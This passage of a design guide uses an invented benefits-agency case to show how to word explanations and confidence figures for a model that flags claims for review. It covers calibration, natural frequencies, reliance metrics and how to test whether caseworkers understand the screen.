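> - The address register lists three adults, but the claim lists two. Look for a notice that someone has moved out.
>
> Nine other facts also affected the score. Earnings data for August is missing.

| Bad version | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "An elevated N_EMP_12M" | "Records show two employers in the past year" | The caseworker can find this in the file. "Elevated" doesn't tell her whether the number is two or ten. |
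| "triggered a flag" | "raised the score more than any other fact" | The number of employers added 0.26 to an average score of 0.20. That makes 0.46, well below the threshold of 0.90. |
| "took a second job without declaring it" | "The claim lists one. Compare the employers' registration numbers" | The two names may belong to one company. The records don't show what the claimant did or intended. |
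| "which led to an overpayment" | "Nobody has confirmed an overpayment" | The weights explain the score. They can't show that an overpayment happened. |
| "A recent move suggests that the household is unstable" | Removed | The move raised the score, but the reason is invented. It is now one of the nine other facts. |
| "INC_CONF_MTHS (14)" | "last confirmed the household's income 14 months ago", with a payslip to look for | The number now has a unit, and the caseworker has something to check. |
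| "N_ADULTS_REG (3)" | "The address register lists three adults", with the number on the claim and a notice to look for | She can see the mismatch and find out whether someone has moved out. |
| "were also significant factors" | "also raised the score, but by less" | "Significant" gives no direction, and the caseworker can't tell how these facts compare with the number of employers. |
| No mention of gaps | The last two lines | Without them, the explanation would look complete. |
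| "Suspend payment" | Removed | The system selects claims for review. The caseworker decides about the payment. |

The designer can add the two employer register entries below the first point, with the registration numbers highlighted, so the caseworker can compare them without leaving the screen.

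## Choosing one number and stating what it means

The caseworker now has three facts to check, but her screen doesn't show how often claims like this one turn out to be in order. The screen could give that rate as a number. Developers usually have several numbers available, and designers often hear that they should show only one. Each extra figure takes time to read, and figures that measure different things can seem to contradict one another. Someone who sees a score of 0.91, an accuracy of 94.7% and a precision of 25% has to work out how all three can be true before she can use any of them. She may instead rely on the one that fits her first impression.

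Showing a single number is also risky, because readers who misread it have nothing else on the screen to correct them. If the screen shows only that the system is 94.7% accurate, the caseworker will probably believe that this flag has a 94.7% chance of being right, when the chance is about 60% on the agency's own figures.

### Five numbers for the same flag

The agency's figures are invented, like the rest of the case. The agency wants to find more errors, meaning claims for which the household received too much money, so it has lowered the score needed for a flag from 0.90 to 0.50. To see how well this works, investigators check 10,000 past claims, including those the model did not flag.

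| | Contained an error | In order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 490 | 650 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Developers would usually report one of three metrics from this table:

- Accuracy is the share of all claims that the model classified correctly: (160 + 9,310) / 10,000 = 94.7%.
- Sensitivity is the share of claims with an error that the model flagged: 160 / 200 = 80%.
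- Precision is the share of flags that were right: 160 / 650 = 24.6%, or about 25%.

Accuracy is a poor guide when errors are rare. A model that never flagged anything would be right about 9,800 of the 10,000 claims, an accuracy of 98%. Under the old threshold, the agency's model would have flagged 100 claims, 60 of them correctly, and missed 140 of the 200 errors. Its accuracy would still have been 98.2%. The new threshold finds 100 more errors but lowers accuracy.

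Precision is closer to what the caseworker wants to know, but it mixes strong flags with weak ones. Splitting the flags by score separates them:

| Score | Flagged claims | Contained an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 or more | 100 | 60 | 60 out of 100 |
| 0.50 to just under 0.90 | 550 | 100 | about 18 out of 100 |

Her claim scored 0.91, so the first row applies. The screen could show that 60 of 100 past claims with similar scores had an error.

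Suppose she suspends payment on 100 such claims and takes whatever number her screen shows as the chance that a claim contains an error.

| Number on the screen | What it measures | Wrong suspensions she would expect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | The model's raw score | 9 |
| 94.7% | Correct results across all claims | About 5 |
| 80% | Errors that the model finds | 20 |
| 25% | Flags of any strength that are right | 75 |
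| 60 out of 100 | Claims with a similar score that had an error | 40 |

About 40 households would wrongly lose income. The first three numbers make suspending payment look much safer than it is, and 25% would make her too quick to dismiss the flag.

The agency can also calculate the last figure from flagged claims alone, whereas for accuracy and sensitivity it would have to investigate thousands of claims that nobody suspects. It should hide the scores from the investigators, who might otherwise find more errors in high-scoring claims because they checked those claims more carefully.

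### Numbers that nobody has explained

Leaving 0.91 on the screen for anyone who is interested may do harm, because unexplained numbers can impress people who don't understand them. Training in AI does not seem to prevent this.

*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared 96 students on an AI course with 83 people who knew nothing about AI or programming. Everyone watched three robots make identical movements to fetch supplies. One robot's display gave reasons in sentences, another's only named each movement, and the third's showed unlabelled numbers, which were the values the algorithm had attached to the possible moves. Viewers could tell from these numbers which move the algorithm rated highest, but not why.

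The AI students found the numbers harder to understand than the plain statements of movement, but ranked the robot with the numbers as more intelligent. Many thought they could use the numbers to diagnose faults, even when they didn't know what the numbers meant. People without AI training preferred the plain statements on every measure except intelligence, where they had no clear preference. Some of them assumed the numbers were precise, or too advanced for them to follow.

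The experiment suggests that developers are poor judges of whether a raw score is harmless. Participants only ranked the robots and gave their reasons, so the results don't show that unexplained numbers lead to worse decisions.

Labelled figures can mislead too. Ehsan and colleagues cite fieldwork in which business analysts saw an AI system's accuracy score as either good or bad, while data scientists thought about which kinds of error lay behind it. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) cites an experiment in which showing people a system's accuracy made them rely on it more, even when that accuracy was only 50% on a yes-or-no question, no better than chance. The agency can keep the figures 0.91 and 94.7% in its technical records.

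### Checking calibration

The raw score would be usable if it were calibrated, so that about 91 out of 100 claims with a score of 0.91 contained an error. A developer can check this in four steps:

1. Collect past claims with known outcomes that the model did not learn from.
2. Sort them into bands by score.
3. In each band, compare the average score with the share of claims that had an error.
4. Plot the two against each other. On this plot, called a reliability diagram, a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal.

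If the average score is 0.94 in the agency's upper band and 0.65 in the lower one, the scores exceed the observed rates by 0.34 and 0.47. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by each band's share of the claims. Here it is (100/650 × 0.34) + (550/650 × 0.47), or about 0.45, and a perfect result would be 0. Relabelling a score of 0.91 as "91% confidence" would therefore be badly wrong.

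Developers can correct a miscalibrated score without retraining the model by fitting a formula that converts raw scores into observed rates. Cao and colleagues did this for a model that classified skin images as benign or cancerous. The model classified about 80% of the 15 images in their experiment correctly, but its average confidence was 88% before the correction and 80% after it. The simplest correction, used in the agency's table, replaces every score in a band with the band's error rate.

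The designer still has to decide which claims count as "like this one". A score of 0.91 is near the bottom of a band that runs from 0.90 to 1, so the true rate for this claim may be below 60%. A band from 0.90 to 0.92 would be a closer match but might contain only ten claims, too few for a reliable rate. Even with 100 claims, the 95% confidence interval around 60% runs from about 50% to 69%.

A model can also be well calibrated without being useful. Since 200 of the 10,000 claims contain an error, a model that gave every claim a score of 0.02 would be perfectly calibrated, but it would not help anyone decide which claims to check.

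### When calibration drifts or differs between groups

A rate from past claims goes out of date when the claims change. If employers start reporting wages every month, for example, households will make fewer mistakes about their earnings. The rate among high-scoring claims might fall to 35 out of 100 while the screen still shows 60, and caseworkers would have no way of noticing.

The agency can watch for this by counting the errors in each new batch of high-scoring claims. If the error rate is still 60%, a batch of 50 claims will contain between 23 and 37 errors about 97% of the time. A batch with only 18 errors would be a strong reason to recalculate the figure, and perhaps to remove it from the screen in the meantime. The EDPS (2026) recommends more formal and robust oversight where the risk to people is high, which seems to include a system that can lead to a household losing its income.

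A figure can also be correct for a set of cases as a whole but wrong for each group within it. Of the 100 high-scoring claims, 60 contain an error. The rate is only 20% (4 of 20) among claims where the model counted an employer twice after a change of name, and 70% (56 of 80) among the rest.

| Claims scoring 0.90 or more | Contained an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Employer has changed its name (20) | 4 | 20 out of 100 |
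| All others (80) | 56 | 70 out of 100 |
| Together (100) | 60 | 60 out of 100 |

The combined figure is too high for the first group and too low for the second. The expected calibration error would not reveal this, because the two gaps cancel within the band. So developers have to repeat the check for each group that matters, including groups defined by age, sex or nationality if the law allows the agency to use that data.

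Even when a score is calibrated within each group, the agency will normally flag a larger share of correct claims from the group whose claims more often contain errors. The caseworker can't fix this disparity from her screen, so the agency has to decide whether it is acceptable before using the model.

### Whether a confidence figure improves decisions

Confidence figures can help people decide when to rely on a system. It is much less certain that they help people make better decisions.

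In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict whether a person in US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. For half of them, each of the model's predictions came with a message saying how many times out of 10 the model was correct on similar people. The researchers had checked that these figures were well calibrated.

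When the model's confidence was above 80%, people who saw the message chose the model's prediction more often than people who didn't. At lower levels the message made little difference. This is roughly how a designer would want people to behave, but the final predictions of people who saw the message were no more accurate than those of people who didn't.

Zhang and colleagues think this was because the same cases were hard for people and the model. Participants were right to be suspicious when the model's confidence was low, but their own guesses were less accurate than the model's at every confidence level.

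An operator can improve on the model only if she has, or can get, information that the model lacks. Zhang and colleagues tried to create this advantage by hiding people's marital status from one version of the model, but this barely reduced the model's accuracy and made no significant difference to how people used it. A caseworker can open a payslip or call an employer, which should give her a larger advantage. The figure is most useful to her as a guide to how much checking a claim deserves.

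To compare formats, Cao and colleagues asked 50 people without medical training to judge the skin images, first alone and then with the model's suggestion. The suggestion came with no confidence figure, a raw percentage, a corrected percentage or a corrected frequency. Only people who saw the frequency were more likely to switch to the model's answer when its confidence was higher.

However, seeing the frequency did not help people reject wrong suggestions. When the model's answer was wrong and differed from their own, people who saw the frequency switched to it in 12 of 21 cases, compared with 8 of 18 among those who saw no figure. This difference could easily be due to chance.

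The wording may have been part of the problem. For one image, the explanation was that out of 100 similar samples, the model would predict 72 to be benign, and 51 of those 72 would be benign. The reader has to divide 51 by 72 to learn that the suggestion is right about 71% of the time. A designer who wants the benefit of a frequency should give only the count of similar suggestions that are right, such as "about 71 out of 100."

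Chen and colleagues report a better result from a small experiment, in which confidence levels made people follow the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong. The experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on the result.

The word "confidence" is itself ambiguous. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about labels such as "85% confidence". Some took the figure as the probability that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked the answer. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

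Warren and colleagues then showed 5,151 people a screenshot of a chatbot's answer. On average, people rated the accuracy of answers with a sign of high confidence at 3.77 out of 5, and those with a sign of low confidence at 3.62. The difference is tiny, given that one version of the sign showed 85% for high confidence and 30% for low. Participants saw only one answer and didn't have to act on it, so operators might pay more attention to the sign. Still, a caseworker who reads "60 of 100 past claims" doesn't have to guess what the number counts.

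### When the confidence is wrong

Miscalibrated confidence can undo much of the benefit of good advice. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) had 126 people identify cities from photos with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The three groups differed only in the AI's average stated confidence.

| Average stated confidence | How often people adopted the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy from the advice |
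|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 percentage points |
| 70% (about right) | 57% | 11.9 percentage points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 percentage points |

People lost a large part of the gain when the AI's confidence was ten percentage points too low or too high. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one noticed that anything was wrong.

In a second experiment, also with 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback on its answers. About three-quarters now recognised the problem. But participants also lost trust in the AI's answers, including the good ones, and did not get significantly better results. A warning on the caseworker's screen that scores tend to be too high would be a poor substitute for correcting the scores.

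People can sometimes learn to correct for a misleading confidence score. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people each judged 50 times whether an AI was right, seeing only its confidence, and were told the answer each time. People with an overconfident AI improved from 55% correct in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten, almost the same as people with a well-calibrated one. When the scale was reversed, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, 44% of people never learned to use it.

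Li and Steyvers describe how people convert a stated confidence *c* into a belief *v* about how likely the AI is to be right:

log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

Here *b* is how much someone trusts the AI in general, and *w* is how strongly they respond to differences in its confidence. Both values shift slightly each time the person learns whether the AI was right. The starting averages were about 0.60 for *b* and 0.69 for *w*. With these values, a person would read a confidence of 90% as almost exactly that, but 50% as about 65% and 10% as about 29%. New users may therefore trust low-confidence outputs too much.

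The caseworker is unlikely to learn in the same way. She may not hear the result of an investigation for months, if at all, and she would need results for many claims with different scores. The agency can collect those results far more easily, so it should make the correction.

A wrong figure can also distort an operator's view of her own judgment. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports that people's confidence in themselves moved towards the confidence the AI displayed. It also found that this increased overconfidence in people who were already too sure of themselves but less confident than the AI. A caseworker in this position who saw "91% confidence" would become even more certain and probably check less.

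### Frequencies, words, colours and ranges

The main evidence for natural frequencies comes from problems in which people have to combine several probabilities. For the benefits model, such a problem might read: "2% of claims contain an error. The model flags 80% of claims with an error and 5% of claims without one. How likely is a flagged claim to contain an error?" The answer is (0.02 × 0.80) / (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05), or about 25%. The problem is much easier with counts. Out of 10,000 claims, the model flags 160 with an error and 490 without one, so 160 of the 650 flagged claims contain an error.

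In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) found that people given problems of this kind reasoned correctly 16% of the time with percentages and 46% with counts. More than half of the attempts still failed with counts. The caseworker doesn't have to do this calculation because the agency has done it for her, so the result only indirectly supports the wording on her screen.

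A count also makes the other outcome easy to see. War on the Rocks' *59 Percent Likely Hostile*, an opinion piece by a military pilot and a data engineer, describes a hypothetical soldier whose tablet shows a 59% chance that a group of men is hostile. Depending on his temperament, he might treat this as a coin toss or as a near-certainty. The writers point out that in 41 cases out of 100 the group would not be hostile. The designer can show both counts so that the caseworker doesn't need to subtract.

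Words such as "likely" are easy to read, but people disagree about what they mean. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked people to interpret sentences from climate reports that used "very likely" for a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" for 10% or lower. Readers typically took "very likely" to mean a considerably lower probability than intended, and "very unlikely" to mean a higher one. Adding the numerical range to the sentence brought their interpretations closer to the intended meaning. An agency that uses such words should add the number, as in "likely (60 out of 100)".

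Colour bands help staff sort a queue. The agency could mark claims that score 0.90 or more in red and other flagged claims in amber. But a claim at 0.899 would look different from one at 0.901, and red could suggest that the agency has found an error. The count should appear beside the colour, which also helps colour-blind staff.

A range, such as "between 50 and 69 out of 100", shows how uncertain the rate itself is, but it may make operators less sure of themselves. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people felt less confident in their decisions when a forecast included its uncertainty, and adding the forecast's past performance did not restore their confidence. Their confidence was unrelated to how well they did the task, so losing some of it was not necessarily bad. The caseworker probably doesn't need a range, because she would check the claim first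 whether the rate was 50% or 69%.

Prediction sets list every answer that the system can't rule out. The developer chooses how often the set should contain the right answer, such as 90% of the time. A nurse might see three possible diagnoses instead of one, and a longer list would mean the system was less certain. Prediction sets suit tasks with many possible answers. With only two, the set for a doubtful claim would be "error or no error", which doesn't help. The 90% is also an average over all cases. Since 98% of the agency's claims contain no error, a system that always gave "no error" would meet the target while missing every error.

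A designer could also mark confidence separately for each part of an output. In an experiment with language models, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking the uncertainty of individual tokens (words or parts of words) made people agree with the AI more, without making them better at spotting errors. Marking the uncertainty of relations within the answer led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches. If each of the caseworker's three facts had its own percentage, she might likewise read the percentages instead of opening the records.

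### What a score from 1 to 20 hides

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool shows how much a simple scale can leave out. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses it to screen reports of child abuse and neglect. Like the model in the Colorado study, it turns the estimated chance that a child will be removed from home into a score from 1 to 20.

The score is a rank in which each step covers about a twentieth of cases, so a 20 means that the estimate is among the highest 5%. A 20 does not mean that removal is certain, or that it is twice as likely as with a 10. The Colorado screeners had good reason to complain that they didn't know enough about what their score meant.

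Applying such a scale to the benefits claims shows how uneven the steps can be. Each step would cover 500 of the 10,000 claims. A score of 20 would go to the 100 claims at 0.90 or above and the 400 claims below them. If errors are spread evenly within each of the agency's score bands, the rates would be:

| Score on the 20-point scale | Claims with an error, out of 500 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | About 133 | 27 out of 100 |
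| 19 | About 29 | 6 out of 100 |
| 18 | About 2 | Less than 1 out of 100 |

The drop from 20 to 19 is very large, while most steps further down would make almost no difference. The top step also gives the caseworker's claim the same score as claims with a much lower error rate. A screener who sees 19 can't tell whether it is nearly as serious as 20.

The scale also doesn't show that the tool predicts removal from home, which is not the same as abuse. Removal depends partly on what the agency and the courts decide, and a child can suffer harm without being removed. A sentence such as "Of 100 children with this score, this many were later removed from home" would make both the rate and the outcome clear. The benefits agency also needs to say what it means by "error", because a caseworker could take it to mean a spelling mistake or fraud.

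### When one number is not enough

The right number depends on the output as well as the system. A caseworker who opens a claim that the model did not flag needs to know that about 4 in 1,000 unflagged claims contain an error, and "60 out of 100" is irrelevant to her. Managers deciding whether the threshold is in the right place need other figures, such as the 40 errors the model missed and the 490 households it flagged wrongly.

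Even for one flagged claim, the caseworker may need a second number if it could change what she does. The rate measures how often such claims contain an error, but not how much money is involved. An overpayment of €15 a month would hardly justify suspending a household's income during an investigation, whereas one of €600 a month might. The amount should appear separately, because multiplying it by the rate would give an expected loss, which is harder to interpret than either number.

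It may be better to show no rate when there are very few similar past cases. If only five earlier claims resemble this one and three contained an error, "60%" would look as reliable as a rate from 100 claims. The screen could instead display a note that there are too few similar claims to give a figure.

She also needs a second number when something she can find out in the file would make the first one wrong. On claims with more than one employer, the screen could read:

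> Of 100 past claims with a score like this one, 60 had an overpayment and 40 did not. In 20 of those 100 claims, two employer names belonged to the same company. Only 4 of those 20 had an overpayment.

The second figure comes from only 20 claims, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 42%. Even 42% is well below 60%, which is reason enough for her to compare the registration numbers before suspending payment.

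## Testing comprehension on the actual task

The caseworker's screen now has three facts to check, a rate for similar claims and another for claims where a company has changed its name. Every line has a reason for being there, but no caseworker has read any of them yet. The agency still has to find out whether caseworkers understand the screen and make better decisions with it, which it can't learn from experiments on other screens.

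### Why results do not transfer

An explanation that works for one task can fail for another. People using the same interface did worse than the AI alone at spotting fake hotel reviews but better than it at classifying birds. Results also depend on the users. Data scientists relied on the child welfare score much more than screeners did, although both groups found the list of factors helpful. The order of steps can matter too. In the apartment experiments, showing the weights was no longer harmful once people estimated each price before seeing the model's prediction.

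Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI when they should. Twenty of them used laypeople or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI system. Most looked at one-off interactions, so they couldn't show how reliance changes as people get to know a system. Seven studies reported that remedies for poor reliance had a positive effect, five reported a negative effect and six reported no explicit effect.

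The maze experiments showed that stakes matter too. A crowd worker loses little by following a wrong flag. A caseworker may have to answer for the decision, but she also has 59 other claims to review that day. It is hard to predict whether accountability or her workload will affect her more, so the agency has to watch caseworkers do the work.

### Setting up the test

The test has six steps:

1. Recruit people like those who will use the screen.
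2. Choose real cases with known outcomes, including some where the system was wrong.
3. Show some participants the output without the explanation.
4. Record what each participant decides and how long it takes.
5. Ask questions that have right and wrong answers.
6. Fix the pass mark before anyone starts.

When recruiting participants, the agency can follow *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an AI assessment catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The catalogue calls for tests showing that users and affected people find explanations clear. Developers who run a study for this purpose should justify their questions and document the results, how they selected participants, how many took part and what qualifications they had. Participants' qualifications should roughly match the target group's. The agency therefore needs caseworkers, including some new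 ones. It should leave out those who helped write the phrase list, because they already know what the phrases mean.

The agency could test caseworkers on 20 closed claims that scored 0.90 or more. To match the rate at work, it should pick 12 that contained an overpayment and eight that were in order. In about three of those eight, the two employer names should belong to one company. With many more wrong flags than this, caseworkers might become more suspicious than they would be at work. No caseworker should get a claim she has handled before. At 60 claims a day, a caseworker has about eight minutes for each, so 20 claims take a little under three hours.

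To find out whether the three facts help, the agency should randomly assign caseworkers to two groups that see the same flag and the same rate, but show the facts to only one group. If it has too few caseworkers for two groups, each can review ten claims with the facts and ten without, while half of her colleagues do the reverse. But a caseworker who has read that the system counts renamed companies twice will remember it when she reviews claims without the facts, so the explanation may appear to help less than it does.

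The questions should come after the last claim, because a question about registration numbers would remind caseworkers to compare them. The explanation should stay on the screen while they answer, as it would at work.

### Six questions about the flagged claim

The table gives six questions about the hypothetical claim. Each has three possible answers, one of which is always "can't tell from this screen".

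| Question | Right answer | Mistake it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Of 100 past claims with a score like this one, how many had no overpayment? | 40 | Treating the flag as near-certain |
| The two employer names turn out to have the same registration number. Is an overpayment now more or less likely than 60 out of 100? | Less likely | Missing the second rate, 4 out of 20 |
| Has anyone confirmed an overpayment on this claim? | No | Taking the flag for a finding |
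| Has the household failed to declare a second job? | Can't tell | Reading two names as two jobs |
| If the records had shown one employer, would the system still have flagged the claim? | Can't tell | Dropping the other checks once the employer question is settled |
| Is the number of employers the most important fact on other flagged claims too? | Can't tell | Looking only at employers on the next claim |

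The screen contains the answers to the first three questions but not the last three, so someone who always chose "can't tell" would get half the questions right. An average of 83% could also mean that every caseworker missed the question about the second job. The agency should therefore report results for each question separately.

Piloting a questionnaire helps remove confusing wording. For *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024), Xuan, Small and colleagues tested their questionnaire on 12 researchers and then on 15 people from the website where they planned to recruit participants.

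Another common test is to have people predict the system's next output. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) points out that marking predictions as right or wrong reveals little when there are many possible outputs. In a board game with 36 squares, most people will fail to name the AI's next move, whether or not they have a good idea of its strategy. The paper proposes partial credit based on how highly the AI rated the square the person chose. Predicting outputs is less relevant to the caseworker, who always has the output in front of her and needs to know how to interpret it.

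### Conclusions that go beyond the explanation

The last three questions in the table may look like tricks, but misreadings of this kind are very common. Xuan, Small and colleagues tested for them with 200 people in the UK, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. Participants read four types of explanation of a model that predicted disease risk:

- a bar chart of how much each factor mattered to the model overall;
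- a map of how one person's prediction would change if two factors changed;
- a counterfactual;
- the model itself, as a decision tree or an equation.

For each type of explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. The bar chart, for example, showed which factor was most important, but not whether a higher insulin level would raise or lower the predicted risk.

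When the explanation gave enough information to judge the statement, participants were right 85% of the time with the map, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the model itself. When it didn't, their best result was 39%, with the counterfactual. Guessing at random among the three answers would have given 33%. On average, participants chose "cannot infer" fewer than two times out of eight, although it was the right answer four times.

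Participants found the map and the bar chart easiest to understand, but they were worse at seeing the limits of these two than the limits of the counterfactual. People who were good at reading what the explanations showed were no better than others at noticing what was missing. With the bar chart and the model itself, participants who drew an unsupported conclusion were more confident than those who realised they couldn't draw one.

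Xuan and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that the more understandable an explanation is, the more it misleads. The model itself was among the hardest to understand, yet participants were not significantly better at seeing its limits than those of the map or the bar chart. The experiment is good evidence that an easy explanation can mislead, but not that a harder one would be safer. The statements also differed between explanations, so some may have been easier to judge, and participants didn't have to make any decisions.

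### Two remedies

Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, propose adding a second explanation that corrects the most likely misreading of the first. This is much shorter than listing everything the first explanation leaves out. Suppose a feature attribution chart shows that cholesterol contributed most to someone's predicted risk of a heart attack. The reader may conclude that lowering cholesterol alone would be enough to change the prediction. A counterfactual could show that a small drop in blood pressure together with more exercise would change it. A reader who saw only the counterfactual might think that blood pressure and exercise had contributed most.

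A good second explanation adds something new, often at a different level of detail. It repeats little but has enough in common with the first for readers to connect them. The researchers write the gain from adding explanation *Y* to explanation *X* as:

IG(*Y*, *X*) = H(*Y*) − I(*X*; *Y*)

H(*Y*) is the amount of understandable information in *Y*, and I(*X*; *Y*) is the part that *X* already contains. The paper suggests some factors for measuring this, such as an explanation's length and the number of new concepts in it, but does not calculate a value for any pair of *X* and *Y*. It leaves testing the idea on users to later work.

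Later interviews suggest that a second explanation may not be enough. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) asked nine people without training in machine learning to interpret explanations of a credit score. Interviewees often kept their earlier misreadings even when they saw three explanations side by side that together contained all the answers. One had used a set of curves to judge which fact mattered most, although the curves could not show this. When a feature attribution chart seemed to agree, this person took it as proof that the curves could be read that way. A chatbot that responded to questions with a more suitable explanation didn't reliably correct such mistakes either.

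The researchers then built a chatbot that also deals with the misreading. It works in four steps:

1. Identify what the user wants to know.
2. Compare this with notes, written by the researchers, on what the current explanation can and can't show.
3. If the current explanation can't show it, give the reason.
4. Display another explanation that contains the answer.

The researchers tested the chatbot with 316 people. Each person saw either a feature attribution chart or individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which show how one applicant's score would change if a single fact changed. Some had only the explanation and a short note on its purpose. Others could also use the chatbot, either in full or in a version that stopped after the third step. Chatbot users studied two applicants and asked at least five questions about each. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants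 without the chatbot. For six of the ten, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often participants recognised this.

| | Explanation only | Chatbot that gave the reason | Full chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution chart | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

Learning to answer "cannot tell" more often would not by itself explain why users of the full chatbot did better, because that habit would have lowered their scores on the other four questions, and they did better on those too. Participants might have picked up the habit because about three-quarters of their questions to the chatbots went beyond the explanation.

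Extra practice is harder to rule out, because chatbot users spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with ten for the others. Participants took the test immediately afterwards, so we don't know whether they retained the lesson, and nobody measured their decisions. Even those who used the full chatbot failed to recognise more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

The agency could try the same two corrections without a chatbot. If several caseworkers conclude that the household has a second job, the line about employers could say, "Two names in the records may not mean two jobs. The registration numbers show whether the names belong to separate companies." The new wording explains why the conclusion doesn't follow and where to find the answer. The agency would have to test it on caseworkers who haven't seen the old version.

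### Asking people whether they understand

Caseworkers may say that a screen is clear when they have misread it, so asking them can't replace a comprehension test, although it would be much quicker. For example, a standard questionnaire by Hoffman and colleagues, reproduced in *EXMOS* (2024), includes the statement "It is easy to follow what the system does." A caseworker who mistakes a score of 60 out of 100 for a 60% chance of fraud could sincerely agree.

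In the chatbot experiment, users of the full chatbot recognised the limits of an explanation at least twice as often as people without a chatbot, but their ratings of how easy the explanation was to understand did not differ significantly. An agency that had collected only questionnaire ratings would have concluded that the chatbot made no difference to understanding.

People are not very accurate at reporting how much they rely on AI either. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' reported reliance on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, so their reports accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it.

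Self-ratings are more useful alongside questions that have right answers. The agency can ask caseworkers how sure they are of each answer and look for mistakes made with high confidence. A caseworker who is wrongly certain the household has hidden a job has no reason to compare the registration numbers.

### Measuring reliance

Caseworkers who understand the screen may still make poor decisions with it, so the agency needs to score the decisions too. The simplest way is to count how often caseworkers follow wrong flags and how often they reject right ones. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, introduced two more specific measures. People decide once on their own, see the AI's advice and then decide again. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out the definitions:

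- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of these in which the person changed to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share of these in which the person's final answer was still right.

Suppose caseworkers review 100 flagged claims, of which 60 contain an overpayment and 40 are in order. Before they see the flag, they wrongly decide to keep paying 20 of the 60 and rightly decide to keep paying 30 of the 40. After they see it, the results might be:

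| | Flag alone | Flag with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changed to the right decision, out of 20 | 15 | 18 |
| Kept the right decision, out of 30 | 18 | 15 |
| RAIR | 75% | 90% |
| RSR | 60% | 50% |
| Right decisions, out of 100 | 73 | 73 |

If caseworkers do not change their minds on the other 50 claims, where they already agreed with the flag, accuracy is the same on both screens. But with the explanation, they stop three more overpayments and wrongly suspend payment to three more households.

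Experiments have found similar trade-offs. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to a higher RAIR than feature-based ones but a lower RSR than no explanation. The review *Explain To Decide* (2023) reports that in a 200-participant experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, explanations affected RAIR but had no significant effect on RSR.

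*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants did not override wrong advice significantly more or less often with explanations (37.7% of the time) than without them (40.0%). The gain in these studies came mainly from accepting good advice, whereas the households in the benefits case need protection from bad advice.

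RAIR and RSR leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed at first, even if both were wrong. In the example, the caseworkers would have wrongly suspended payment on ten claims even without a flag. If a line about registration numbers changed their minds, neither measure would improve. The agency should therefore also report how many of the 40 correct claims ended in suspension, which here is 22 with the flag alone and 25 with the explanation.

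Asking for a first decision also changes the task. Twenty of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review did this, but at work the caseworker sees the flag as soon as she opens the claim. If she forms a view before seeing the flag, she may find it easier to disagree with the system. The agency should show the flag from the start in its main test, as in normal work. If it wants to measure RAIR and RSR, it can run a separate round with a first decision.

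Comparing the results with published ones requires care because researchers use the same terms differently. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies that counted how often people followed wrong advice and rejected right advice, ten that used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and two that classified the AI's influence as beneficial or harmful. If someone corrects her own mistake after seeing right advice, most researchers would call this appropriate, but under the approach in the last two studies it is "beneficial over-reliance".

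Other measures don't separate good reliance from bad. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls one of these the switch fraction. It is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the system's answer. In the example, it rises from 54% to 66% with the explanation, but half of the additional switches are mistakes.

### How many caseworkers to test

Suppose the agency wants at least 80% of its caseworkers to answer all six questions correctly. It tests 20, and 18 of them do. That is 90%, but with so few people the result could owe a lot to who happened to take part. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of plausible values for all caseworkers:

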